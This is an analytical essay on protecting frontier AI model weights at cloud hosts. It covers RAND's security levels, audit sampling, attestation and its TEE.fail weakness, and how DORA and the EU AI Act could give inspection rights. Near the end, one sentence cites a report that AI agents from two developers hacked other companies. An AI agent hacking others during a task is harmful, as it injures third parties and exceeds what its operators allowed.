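When customers' records leak, a bank can replace cards, reset passwords and pay compensation, though it cannot make the leaked details private again. A developer can also change every password and key after its model weights are stolen, but this does not affect the thief's copy.

A stolen copy of a model is cheap to run. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). RAND also knew of one leading model, and arguably a second, that had already leaked permanently. A stolen model loses commercial value as better ones appear, but anyone with a copy can still use any help it can give with a biological weapon.

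Finding a weak control early therefore matters more to a developer than to a bank. If somebody exploits a weakness in March and the bank finds it in December, the bank can fix it and repair much of the damage. A developer can also fix the weakness, but the fix does not undo the theft of its weights.

### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts and proposed five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. RAND wrote the levels for developers, but a developer that rents its machines depends on the host to carry out many of the measures.

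| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what the host must provide |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | An ordinary guarded data centre; a log of access to the weights |
| SL2 | Most professionals looking for easy targets | Entry for authorised people only; logged visitors; a key-management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A network dedicated to sensitive data; machines shared with no other organisation; frequent sweeps for intruders and hidden devices |
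| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | A separate room; hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing; logs that nobody can edit |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation; armed guards; supervision of everyone who enters |

According to RAND, a standard cloud provider's data centres meet the physical requirements of SL1 and SL2. For SL3, RAND said that standard AWS was not enough, but gave AWS GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for sensitive government work, as an example of a suitable network. It suspected that no standard cloud service could meet SL4, though a "more boutique service" might.

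The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. An auditor can therefore check whether a host has the SL4 measures in place, but not whether those measures would stop the attackers they are meant to stop.

### What would the auditor check against?

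RAND said its security levels were not a complete standard or a compliance regime. An auditor needs more exact criteria, but a SOC 2 report only measures a provider against its own commitments. IAPS, a think tank that consulted 21 experts, found in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommended starting from a proven baseline and adding what AI needs.

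*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, takes that approach. It adds requirements to the general catalogue of security controls published by NIST, the US standards agency. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, produced the draft after consulting security staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The standard is meant to protect against attackers equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

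NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), published in July, examines threats to computers, storage and networks. It leaves buildings, staff and the supply chain to a separate effort, so it omits much of what a bank's auditors inspect on site. The agenda for a NIST workshop that month included a talk on a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026). That standard may be the most useful one for auditors in the near term, because a commercial host could plausibly meet it.

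RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that proven technology is enough to build an SL5 site for running finished models. Such a site would have fixed software, few connections and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, so it would not suit a popular chatbot.

### What an auditor could examine

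**Staff.** In the earlier example, forty engineers had permanent access that most of them rarely needed. An auditor could identify these engineers by comparing the provider's access list with its approvals, login records and door records. The auditor could get better evidence from a practical test, by asking an engineer to copy a dummy file as large as the weights and checking whether the system requires a second person's approval. RAND's SL3 limits the ability to copy the weights to at most 20 people and bans permanent access.

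An auditor cannot see motives. RAND points out that a spy can pose as anyone and choose a story to fit an employee's beliefs, so an engineer might help a foreign state without knowing it. Every step the engineer took could have a valid approval. RAND also cites a US Defense Department finding that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data out. An auditor can check how staff report such worries and how managers handled past reports, but in most cases there may be no report to find.

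Many servers contain a small extra processor, called a baseboard management controller, that lets administrators restart and repair the machine remotely. Guo and Tomlinson explain that it works independently of the operating system and can install firmware and change how the server starts. An auditor could check who can reach these controllers, whether they sit on a separate network, and how quickly the provider installs security fixes. A penetration test would provide stronger evidence than a network diagram.

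Neither would reveal a flaw that only the attacker knows about, and RAND expects capable attackers to have several of these at a time. The auditor may not learn of known flaws either. The Atlantic Council's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Infrastructure Protection* notes that cloud companies pay outside researchers to report flaws, but that these programmes are voluntary and don't require public reporting. There is also no mechanism for spotting flaws that several clouds share, so an auditor at Google might never learn of a weakness reported to Amazon.

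An auditor could check which people and programs may use the key that decrypts the weights, and confirm that an attempt to export the key fails. The auditor could also compare the developer's record of model starts with the cloud provider's log of key releases. If the developer started its model 500 times in June but the key service released the key 503 times, the three extra releases would need an explanation. This comparison covers every use of the key instead of a sample, provided the provider's log is complete. But it does not show what happens after a legitimate release, when the weights are unencrypted in memory.

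An auditor could compare the firmware on a server with the manufacturer's signed version to detect malicious firmware, which can survive a new operating system and even a new disk. The check is weak if the auditor relies on the version the server reports, since malicious firmware can falsify that report.

Thiergart and colleagues want buyers of AI chips to test a sample before accepting delivery, to confirm that the rest of the server cannot read the chip's protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. They also want physical inspections, for example with X-rays, and contract clauses that extend security duties to subcontractors, with checks on suppliers four or five steps back in the supply chain.

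Testing a sample is a good way to find a design fault, because every chip has the fault, but it will probably miss a single doctored chip. If one chip in a delivery of 50,000 has been doctored, a random sample of 100 has a 0.2% chance of including it. A backdoor added to all the chips during manufacture would be in every sample, but it might look like part of the design.

### Three sessions in 10,000

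The same problem affects checks on staff. Suppose a provider's administrators log in to the relevant machines 10,000 times in a year, and three of those sessions are malicious. An auditor picks 60 sessions at random.

The chance that any particular malicious session is left out of the sample is 9,940 in 10,000, or 0.994. The chance that all three are left out is about 0.994 × 0.994 × 0.994, or 98.2%, so the auditor has only about a 1.8% chance of seeing at least one. If a reviewer would recognise half of the malicious sessions they read, the chance of catching any falls to about 0.9%.

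A random sample of 60 sessions is large enough to find common lapses, which is mostly what auditors use random samples for. If 5% of sessions lacked proper approval, the sample would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But a thief needs only a few sessions, which the sample could easily miss.

Targeted review works better because it uses what is known about theft. The provider's software could flag sessions that accessed a machine holding weights when there was no repair request, or that sent out unusual amounts of data. Suppose it flags 200 sessions, including two of the three malicious ones.

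| What the auditor reads | Chance of seeing a malicious session |
|---|---|
| 60 random sessions out of 10,000 | 1.8% |
| About 2,060 random sessions out of 10,000 | 50% |
| About 6,300 random sessions out of 10,000 | 95% |
| 60 random sessions out of the 200 flagged | 51% |
| All 200 flagged sessions | 100% |

The improvement depends entirely on the flags. An insider who knows the rules can copy the weights during a real repair without triggering a flag. Reading some random sessions too, and changing the rules without telling the administrators, is therefore worthwhile. At SL3, RAND asks for continuous manual checks, either random or "intelligently sampled", alongside automatic detection of unusual activity.

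### Thirteen minutes and a yearly audit

A one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to copy over a connection of ten gigabits a second. A thief may need days to reach the file, but can still be gone long before the next audit. If an intrusion lasts three days and the auditors' fieldwork lasts six weeks of the year, the chance that they overlap is about 12%, assuming the thief doesn't know the audit dates. (An insider probably would.)

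Logs can show auditors what happened before their visit, but only if no intruder has altered them. Guo and Tomlinson criticise traditional audits for relying on "point-in-time snapshots" and call for automatic, real-time logging. At SL4, RAND wants logs that nobody can edit, for example because they are sent over a one-way connection to a separate network. An auditor can check that connection in one visit, and it continues to protect the logs after the auditor leaves.

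An audit is therefore more useful for testing alarms than for finding thieves. RAND's SL4 includes software that sits beside the weights and constantly tries to send data out, and a team that looks for creative ways to do the same. An auditor could review the results and run an unannounced test with a dummy file, recording whether an alarm went off and how long someone took to cut the connection.

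The Foundation for American Innovation warns that ordinary monitoring may not handle the volume of data in an AI data centre, and that stopping an intrusion may mean losing expensive computing time. The auditor should therefore find out who has the authority to halt a training run outside working hours.

A limit on outgoing data slows theft even when nobody recognises the thief. As an example for SL4, RAND suggests that the hardware should let out no more than 5% of the weights' size in a year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes, so copying the whole file would take 20 years. But a compressed or partial copy may be good enough for a thief, and RAND advises assuming that the useful part is at least ten times smaller, which would take two years or less to copy at the same rate.

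An auditor can easily measure how much data a cable can carry, but the experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about limiting that capacity. Some considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and severely hamper legitimate work.

### How a distant chip proves what it is running

Most of the routes above lead to the same place, a machine whose memory holds unencrypted weights. Confidential computing is meant to make that memory unreadable even to the machine's operator. Remote attestation lets the developer check the machine before trusting it. In simplified form, the process works like this:

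1. The manufacturer builds a secret identity key into each chip and publishes a certificate that vouches for it.
2. As the chip starts, its hardware calculates a fingerprint of the firmware and settings. Even a small change produces a different fingerprint.
3. The developer sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and the fingerprint with its key, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
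4. The developer's computer checks the signature, the certificate and the fingerprint against a list of approved versions.
5. If everything matches, the developer sends the key to the weights in a form that only this chip can open.
6. The chip blocks the rest of the server from its protected memory, decrypts the weights there and runs the model. It encrypts anything it sends out before restoring the server's access.

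Under this arrangement, the forty engineers could still restart the server or switch it off, but their administrator access would no longer be enough to read the weights.

RAND found overwhelming agreement among experts that this was the right next step, though in mid-2024 it considered the technology unready for everyday use on AI chips. It also required that the hardware resist physical attacks, and that the key that encrypts the weights originate inside the protected area and never leave it. The chip must run only audited, signed code that cannot output anything except the model's answers.

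### Where the protection fails

Commercial products do not yet meet all these conditions. Thiergart and colleagues note that manufacturers do not design their products to stop physical attacks. They also found that Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips depend on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code. A weakness in the main processor can therefore undermine the AI chip's protection.

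In October 2025, academic researchers showed how this could happen with an attack they named TEE.fail. Using equipment costing less than $1,000, they monitored the connection between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered the key that an Intel processor uses for attestation. They could then make unprotected machines pass as protected ones, including machines with Nvidia AI chips. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a cloud provider's own staff have.

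Software can fail too, even if the chip works as designed. Attestation confirms that a machine is running an approved program, but the program may contain a mistake. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could combine several permitted operations to extract data that no single operation would release. They point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't require customers to trust the main processor and verifies the order in which the chip performs its tasks.

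The effect on speed appears modest, at least for running models. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested Nvidia's earlier H100 chips and measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical queries, and almost none for larger models and longer texts. Most of the delay came from moving data between the main processor and the AI chip. Their models were much smaller than frontier models, which run across many chips and also need encryption for the connections between them. A 7% slowdown across an entire $10 billion computing bill would cost about $700 million.

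### Does attestation replace the audit?

Attestation can check every machine each time the model starts, whereas an auditor visits once a year and looks at a few. It also relies much less than an audit does on the provider's word about what software is running.

But attestation makes the developer depend on the chip manufacturer to protect its signing keys, on the developer's own staff to approve only safe code, and on guards to keep people with tools away from the servers. Somebody has to check all three. Attestation therefore replaces much of the work of checking software versions, but it makes physical inspection more important because the developer can't tell a forged attestation from a real one.

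An audit right against the cloud provider could get an auditor into the server room, but it covers only part of what keeps model weights safe, because the chip's design belongs to another company. Thiergart and colleagues advise developers to negotiate with chipmakers while a chip is still being designed, because security features take years to develop. A developer that first raises the issue in an annual audit is several years too late to influence the design.

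### When the auditor is the leak

Every auditor who learns how a host protects weights is another person a spy could approach. RAND lists suppliers with access to sensitive information as one route attackers could use to reach weights. It cites the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which attackers used a subcontractor's stolen credential. The breach affected the records of tens of millions of background checks.

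An auditor is unlikely to walk out with the weights themselves because, as IAPS points out, nobody can memorise a terabyte. But RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away valuable research methods. As in banking, an auditor's notes could also help an attacker, especially if they list unfixed weaknesses.

The strictest security levels conflict with a bank's "unrestricted" right of access. At SL4, RAND would bar third parties from the weights and the protected area around them, and would ban phones and laptops nearby. Thiergart and colleagues would admit visitors to an SL5 site, but only if someone with the highest clearance escorts them at all times and everything they do is logged.

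Yet from SL3 upwards, RAND also calls for an elite external team to test the defences, with access to the system's design, its code and employees' credentials. To reconcile these demands, outsiders could study the design and try to break in, while the developer's vetted staff carry out the auditors' checks inside the protected area. Dummy files can stand in for the weights, and auditors can read logs on site without taking copies.

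The risk also grows with the number of organisations that keep the evidence. Suppose 40 institutions share the notes from a pooled audit, as banks do, and each independently has a 1% chance of losing control of them in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 33%. The risk would be much lower if a single specialist firm kept the evidence and gave each developer only its conclusions. But the developers would then have little way to notice anything the firm had missed, so they would need to change firms from time to time, and each change would reveal the secrets to more people.

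## What changes if AI developers come under financial supervision?

An AI developer is a customer of its cloud host and a supplier to its own customers, some of which are banks. *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI. When a bank buys ongoing access to a model, the developer becomes one of its technology suppliers under DORA. If the developer runs the model on rented machines, its cloud host becomes a subcontractor. The bank may then have the right to inspect the machines that hold the developer's weights, even if the developer does not.

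On 31 July 2026 the ESAs issued a statement on how financial firms should manage the risks from frontier AI. The law firm Goodwin points out in *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) that the statement puts no new legal duties on developers. But it describes risks that banks should worry about, and banks pass such concerns on to their suppliers. Goodwin expects banks to ask developers how they govern the development of their models, how far they depend on cloud companies, and whether they impose the bank's terms on those companies. It thinks these checks will come to resemble the ones banks already make on cloud providers.

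### From the bank to the hyperscaler

Suppose a bank uses a developer's model to screen card payments for fraud, and the developer runs the model on a hyperscaler's machines. The payments stop if the screening stops, so the model supports a critical function. The rules for subcontracting are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025), in force since 22 July 2025. They work like this:

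1. Before signing, the bank decides whether the developer may subcontract any of the service. It may agree only if the developer can identify its subcontractors, choose them competently and monitor the risks they create.
2. The bank's contract with the developer includes the rights in Article 30(3)(e) of DORA. The bank, its appointed auditor and its supervisor can inspect the developer's part of the service.
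3. The same contract must specify that the hyperscaler will grant the bank and the authorities "the same rights of access, inspection, and audit". The authorities include those that deal with failing banks.
4. The developer puts matching terms into its own contract with the hyperscaler. These flow-down clauses must also cover security standards, contingency plans, and what the hyperscaler has to monitor and report.
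5. The bank looks further down the chain. If the hyperscaler depends on another company to run the building, the bank should find out, and should concentrate on the subcontractors whose failure would impair the security or continuity of the service.

The rules get weaker towards the end of the subcontracting chain. An earlier draft required banks to monitor the chain, but the final text omits this requirement "on technical legislative grounds", according to Eurofi's *Cyber resilience first lessons from DORA* (2025). Banks still have reason to monitor the chain because they remain responsible for the whole service.

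As with any technology contract, the inspection rights are compulsory only for critical or important functions. Whether a bank's auditors can inspect the servers therefore depends on how the bank uses the model's answers. If the bank used the same model to summarise meetings, the rights would not have to pass down.

Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, said in September 2026 that most current uses of AI in finance involve limited autonomy. Even a use with limited autonomy, such as a simple fraud filter, can be critical. AI agents are beginning to take on more discretion in areas such as trading strategies, and banks will find it harder to call those uses unimportant.

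### Who gets the right to inspect?

The bank and the authorities get it. The developer does not.

| | Rights over the developer | Rights over the hyperscaler |
|---|---|---|
| The bank | Access, inspection and audit | Access, inspection and audit |
| The authorities | Access, inspection and audit | Access, inspection and audit |
| The developer | – | Security standards, monitoring and reports; no right to inspect |

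The developer does gain an argument to use with the hyperscaler. It has to promise the bank that it will monitor every subcontracted service that supports the critical function, and it can say that it cannot honestly promise this without seeing, for example, who has access to the machines. This is the closest a developer can come to a bank's claim that the law requires an inspection clause.

The argument is weaker than the bank's because the regulation requires a reporting clause but leaves most of its contents to the parties, and does not define how much monitoring is enough. A hyperscaler could offer its SOC 2 report and a quarterly summary, and the bank might accept that. A developer that drafts the clause carefully could get much more, such as a notice each time the host's staff log in to a machine that runs the model.

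A developer might also learn of a security problem from the bank's audit. Suppose the bank's auditor visits the hyperscaler and finds that the forty engineers from the earlier example have permanent access to the machines that screen payments. The developer answers to the bank for the hyperscaler's work, so the bank will probably tell the developer to get this fixed, which would also protect the weights.

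A bank that audits a hyperscaler is looking for threats to its payments and its customers' data. If the auditor found that an engineer could copy an AI developer's model weights without affecting either, the bank might reasonably treat this as the developer's problem and leave it out of the report. The bank's confidentiality terms with the hyperscaler might even forbid it from telling the developer.

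The regulation binds the bank and does not oblige a hyperscaler to accept the flow-down clauses. Hyperscalers already have similar terms for their own banking customers, so the clauses should not be hard to draft, but their incentives to accept them are mixed. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to AI models through their own platforms, and a bank that can't get the required terms through the developer may buy from the platform instead. However, a hyperscaler that refused the clauses would risk annoying a developer that spends billions with it.

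A developer must tell the bank about a material change to its subcontractors, such as a new hosting provider, early enough for the bank to assess the risk. It may go ahead only once the bank has approved the change or let the notice period pass without objecting. If it goes ahead before then, the bank can have a right to end the contract.

This could be awkward for a company like Anthropic, which signed up several new hosts in 2026 because it needed capacity quickly. It could serve banks from a few approved hosts and everyone else from the rest. That would satisfy the banks, but copies of the same weights might then sit at hosts that no bank has a right to inspect.

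### Buying the model through a hyperscaler's platform

A bank can avoid much of this negotiation by buying access to the model from the hyperscaler. The hyperscaler is then the bank's direct supplier, and its standard terms for financial firms include the audit clause. Microsoft's *DORA contract mapping* covers the subcontracting rules as well as Article 30.

The bank still has to read the definitions. Microsoft's DORA addendum, in the Italian copy on the website of the reseller Bechtle, defines critical or important online services as those the customer has configured so they can support its critical or important functions, and also refers to Microsoft's product documentation. A bank that set up its fraud screening in some other way might have to argue that the stronger terms apply.

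Whether a bank has the right to inspect an AI developer depends on who runs the model. If the hyperscaler forwards the bank's queries to the developer's own machines, the developer is a subcontractor and has to grant the bank inspection rights. If the hyperscaler runs the model itself and the developer only licenses the weights, the developer may not be providing a continuing service. The bank would then have inspection rights over the hyperscaler but perhaps not over the developer.

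The licence is worse for the security of the weights than subcontracting. Under a licence, the hyperscaler is no longer the developer's subcontractor for the bank's service, so the bank's contract does not require the developer to set security standards for the hyperscaler or monitor it. The developer has only the protections it negotiated in the licence.

As one example of such terms, the French developer Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* require a customer with access to the weights to protect them at least as strictly as its own secrets of similar sensitivity. The customer must also tell Mistral immediately about any unauthorised access. The weights are therefore guaranteed only as much protection as the customer gives its own secrets, and the customer can't report a theft it doesn't notice. A hyperscaler would presumably negotiate its own version.

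### What AI companies publish about DORA

Some AI companies already publish DORA terms for their customers. DeepL, a German company known for translation software, divides the requirements among three documents. According to DeepL's *DORA Addendum*, the main agreement describes the service, the addendum covers termination and cooperation, and the data processing agreement governs audit rights.

Privacy law already requires an audit right in a data protection document, so it is convenient to put DORA's audit right there too. But DORA's right covers the whole service, including parts that handle no personal data. A bank that uses DeepL for something critical should check that the audit clause is equally broad.

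CodeRabbit sells an AI tool for reviewing software. Its *DORA Addendum* has the customer acknowledge that the tool supports "software development functions only" and so does not directly support any critical or important function. If that is right, the bank does not need the stronger audit clause.

The sentence in the supplier's contract may well be right for many customers, since a bank can usually keep taking payments while its code-review tool is down. But the bank has to make this judgement itself, and the contract does not excuse it if the judgement is wrong. Software changes are a common cause of major incidents at banks, so a bank that relies heavily on an AI tool to check changes to its payment software should be cautious about accepting the sentence.

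CodeRabbit's addendum also covers resale. Reselling the tool to a financial firm counts as subcontracting under DORA, but the customer reselling it may not assign its rights under the addendum without CodeRabbit's written consent. If the financial firm wanted rights of its own, the reseller would need to ask CodeRabbit.

It is less clear what Anthropic and OpenAI offer. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), part of its commercial terms, governs how the company processes customers' data, but DORA's requirements are broader. Both companies may give banks DORA terms on request, though a large bank would try to negotiate its own in any case.

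### What officials said in Paris

A supplier with enough financial customers can also come under the ESAs' direct oversight. According to Business Quarter, officials at the DORA conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future. It named only one official, Marc Andries, the ESAs' joint oversight director for DORA, who indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework. There is no timetable for designating any of them. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) reported more cautiously that DORA "could eventually reach" such companies.

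These remarks are an expectation. The ESAs have not designated a specialist AI developer or said which ones they have in mind.

DORA lets suppliers apply for designation instead of waiting for the ESAs to designate them. An AI developer might apply in the hope that banks would each ask it fewer questions once it could tell them that European authorities examine it. Banks would probably ask just as many, because they keep all their own duties to check a designated supplier.

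If banks mostly use a developer's models for drafting and research, the developer might not meet the criteria even with thousands of financial customers. How banks buy the models could also matter. If a bank goes through a hyperscaler's platform, the hyperscaler is its direct supplier, so the ESAs would have to trace the bank's indirect reliance on the developer.

OpenAI could easily meet the requirement to have an EU subsidiary, since its customers in the European Economic Area already contracted with OpenAI Ireland Ltd under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2024).

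The developer would get no new right to inspect its host. But the ESAs already oversee the largest hosts, so they could compare what a developer believes about its host's security with their own findings. If the two differed, the ESAs could recommend that the developer monitor its host more closely, though they might not be able to tell it why. According to Pinsent Masons, the ESAs have also "initiated targeted engagement" with some designated providers to understand how those providers are handling the risks from frontier AI.

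### The British recommendation

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* connects this recommendation with the designation of four cloud companies in July.

The government has followed the part about cloud providers. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, its list of designated providers includes no specialist AI developer. It could argue that Google and Microsoft are also major AI providers, but it designated them because financial firms rely on their services, and designating them does not bring Anthropic or OpenAI under oversight.

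Regulators may soon have better evidence on whether to bring AI developers under financial supervision. From 18 March 2027, many British financial firms must keep a register of their material suppliers and submit it every year. The FCA has indicated that these registers will help it identify companies to recommend to the Treasury.

### Would oversight reach unreleased weights?

Financial oversight would mostly miss the weights of unreleased models, which may be a developer's most valuable. In Osborne Clarke's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2025), a copy of DORA marked up with proposed amendments, Article 1 covers the security of systems "supporting the business processes of financial entities", and a cluster of chips training next year's model does not support any bank's business.

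The boundary is less clear than that, because developers reuse staff, software and weights. The table gives a plausible reading of how much a bank's auditor could examine if the bank uses a model for a critical function.

| What a thief might copy | Could the bank's auditor examine its protection? |
|---|---|
| The copy of the model that serves the bank | Yes |
| A version trained further on the bank's data | Yes, if the bank's service uses it |
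| The developer's master copy of the model | Arguably |
| A copy at another host that serves other customers | Probably not |
| An unreleased model on a training cluster | Only where it shares systems with the bank's service |

A bank's audit rights arguably extend to the master copy of the weights, because DORA also protects integrity. If somebody secretly altered the weights before the developer copied them to the bank's service, the bank's fraud screening might let certain payments through. The bank therefore has a good reason to ask who can change the master copy. It would often also learn who can read it, although it has no particular interest in that.

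Shared systems could let an auditor check some of the security protecting unreleased models. If a developer uses the same login system for its training cluster and the machines that serve banks, an auditor who finds that it accepts stolen passwords has found a weakness in both. Fixing it would help protect the unreleased weights. But a careful developer would keep the two networks separate, which is more secure and leaves the auditor less to examine.

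The ESAs would face much the same limit if they designated the developer, since their oversight concerns the risks that a supplier poses to financial firms. A thief might use a stolen model to attack banks, which is a real danger if the model is good at hacking. But if the ESAs used that danger to justify going beyond the limit, they would stretch DORA a long way, because the same reasoning would let them inspect any company that owned something useful for robbing a bank.

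The EU's definition of frontier AI includes models "under development", and the ESAs' July statement uses that definition. But the statement is about what banks should do to protect themselves, so the wording does not give anyone access to a developer's training cluster.

The EU's AI Act can apply to a developer whether or not banks buy its models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other companies. Lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act reaches, too.

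## How could AI developers obtain comparable rights, and should they?

Banks' inspection rights can extend to an AI developer's host, but the rights belong to the banks and don't cover most unreleased models. There are four other ways to have the machines that hold a developer's weights inspected. The developer could negotiate an inspection clause with each host, or audit hosts jointly with other developers. A law could require developers to protect their weights, which would push them to demand matching clauses from hosts. Finally, a public authority could inspect the hosts itself.

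Nobody appears to have published a plan for bank-style audit clauses or joint audits for AI developers, so any detailed version has to be extrapolated from banking. OpenAI called for audits designed for AI in 2024, but did not specify who would have the right to carry them out. Heim, Fist and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that governments should regulate the companies that rent out computing for frontier AI.

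### A clause in each contract

A developer can ask each host for an inspection clause, which contract law would make binding. An AI version of the banks' terms might provide that:

- an outside auditor acceptable to both sides may enter the sites and examine the staff access, firmware and management systems that affect the weights,
- the auditor comes once a year, and also after an incident or a credible warning,
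- the auditor may read complete access logs on site and test alarms with dummy files,
- the host obtains the same rights from its subcontractors, and
- the host fixes serious findings by an agreed date, or the developer may leave and stop paying its minimum commitment.

Only the developer could enforce these terms, and its best way to do so would be the right to stop paying. Damages can't undo a theft, and the developer's threat to leave is hardly credible unless leaving reduces what it owes.

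The main objection is that a developer short of chips will drop the audit and access clause to get chips sooner, and because these contracts are secret, nobody outside will know. A developer could make this harder by publicly promising to keep its strongest models only at hosts it can inspect, though it could later change the promise.

Individual contracts also do little for small developers. A host could fix this by publishing a standard addendum for AI customers. The hyperscalers did this for banks, but only because the law required the terms.

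### A joint audit body

The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious industry body to organize joint audits. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but it does not appear to have proposed auditing cloud hosts.

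Developers that share a host could follow the procedure of CCAG, the European banks' audit group, but appoint a specialist firm to do the audit. As in banking, each developer would still need an audit right in its own contract, and the host would have to waive its confidentiality terms.

Developers would save less than banks do by pooling audits, because large AI developers often rent whole clusters built to their own specifications. In the CCAG managers' illustration, 80 of every 100 units of the provider's effort are the same for every customer, so auditing for three customers together would take 140 units instead of 300. If only 40 units were common to three developers, the total would be 220.

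Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibit agreements between companies that restrict competition. An auditor's notes might reveal how many chips a rival has, when its next training run will finish and perhaps what it pays. Competition authorities are especially wary of rivals exchanging such information.

An agreement among developers not to rent from a host that failed its audit would be riskier still, because a court might treat it as a boycott. Negotiating prices and terms together could also create legal risk. Under the European Commission's guidelines, joint purchasing is usually considered harmless if the buyers' combined market share is no more than 15%, but the leading developers' combined share of the AI model market is surely much larger.

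Careful design would remove most of the antitrust risk. The audit firm could keep each developer's details from the others, and each developer could decide independently whether to keep renting. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They had in mind technical information such as malware signatures, so a joint audit would need separate legal advice. But CCAG's members also compete with each other, and they have audited hyperscalers together since 2017.

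The banks' model is less helpful when Forum members own the clouds being audited. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would help run audits of themselves, and could learn how the auditors planned to test a competitor's cloud. The Forum could bar each company from decisions about its own cloud, but these three made up half of its six members in 2024.

A separate body made up only of tenants would have fewer conflicts of interest. Anthropic and OpenAI are the natural members, and Meta could join for the capacity it rents. Google could also take part in an audit of SpaceX, because it is a customer there. The body would be much smaller than CCAG, but its average member would spend far more on cloud capacity.

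### Does the EU AI Act already require this?

Article 55 of the EU AI Act imposes a roughly comparable legal duty on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Article's first paragraph, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires these developers to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The wording makes no exception for rented infrastructure, so developers that rent still have this duty.

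Recital 115 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) mentions model theft and unauthorised access among the threats, and suggests protecting weights and servers with measures including physical access controls.

The European Commission enforces the duty through its AI Office. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to request information, get access to models and order recalls were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

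The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the details. Developers may demonstrate compliance by following the code or by other means. The code's security commitment applies throughout a model's life, until the developer publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them. It therefore covers models still being trained on a cluster, which financial oversight would mostly miss.

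Neither the security commitment nor the appendix that details it mentions cloud hosts or contract clauses. But a developer that rents its machines would need the host's help with much of the list. The right-hand column of the table is an inference from the code's text.

| What the code asks of the developer | What it would need from a host |
|---|---|
| A secure register of every device and location that stores the weights | A list of machines, backups and replaced disks |
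| Data-centre access for required staff only, with regular inspections for unauthorised people or devices | Entry records, and either a visit or the host's own inspection reports |
| Explicit authorisation of every person and program with access to the weights, checked at least every six months | A list of the host's engineers and automated tools with such access |
| Background checks on employees and contractors who might obtain access | Evidence of how the host vets its staff |
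| Confidential computing "as appropriate" | Suitable chips, correctly configured |
| Frequent simulated attacks to test network and physical access | Permission to attack the host's systems and try its doors |

The six-monthly check is the most useful for the earlier example, in which forty engineers had permanent access to the machines. If the check covers a host's staff, the developer has to decide twice a year whether each of the forty needs access, and it can't do that without a list of who they are. Citing that requirement would be a much better argument to take to CoreWeave than a general request for more information.

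A host could still resist granting these rights. The code lets a developer replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, so a host might offer certificates or a summary of its own inspections. The code also doesn't specify who must carry out the site inspections. It requires regular independent reviews of a developer's security only if the developer's internal expertise is inadequate, which Anthropic or OpenAI would be very unlikely to admit.

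The AI Office could apply more pressure through the Model Report, which a developer following the code submits before it puts a model on the market. The developer must explain in the report how its security meets the goal it has set, and include any available independent reviews, subject to confidentiality. An official could then ask how the developer knows who can enter a rented building. After a few such questions, developers might start to demand inspection clauses even without a change in the law.

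A firmer solution would be to copy DORA and list the clauses that a hosting contract must contain, including access for the developer, its auditor and the AI Office. The developer could then tell the provider, as a bank can, that it is not allowed to sign a contract without these clauses. This is an extrapolation, and the code's drafters did not propose it.

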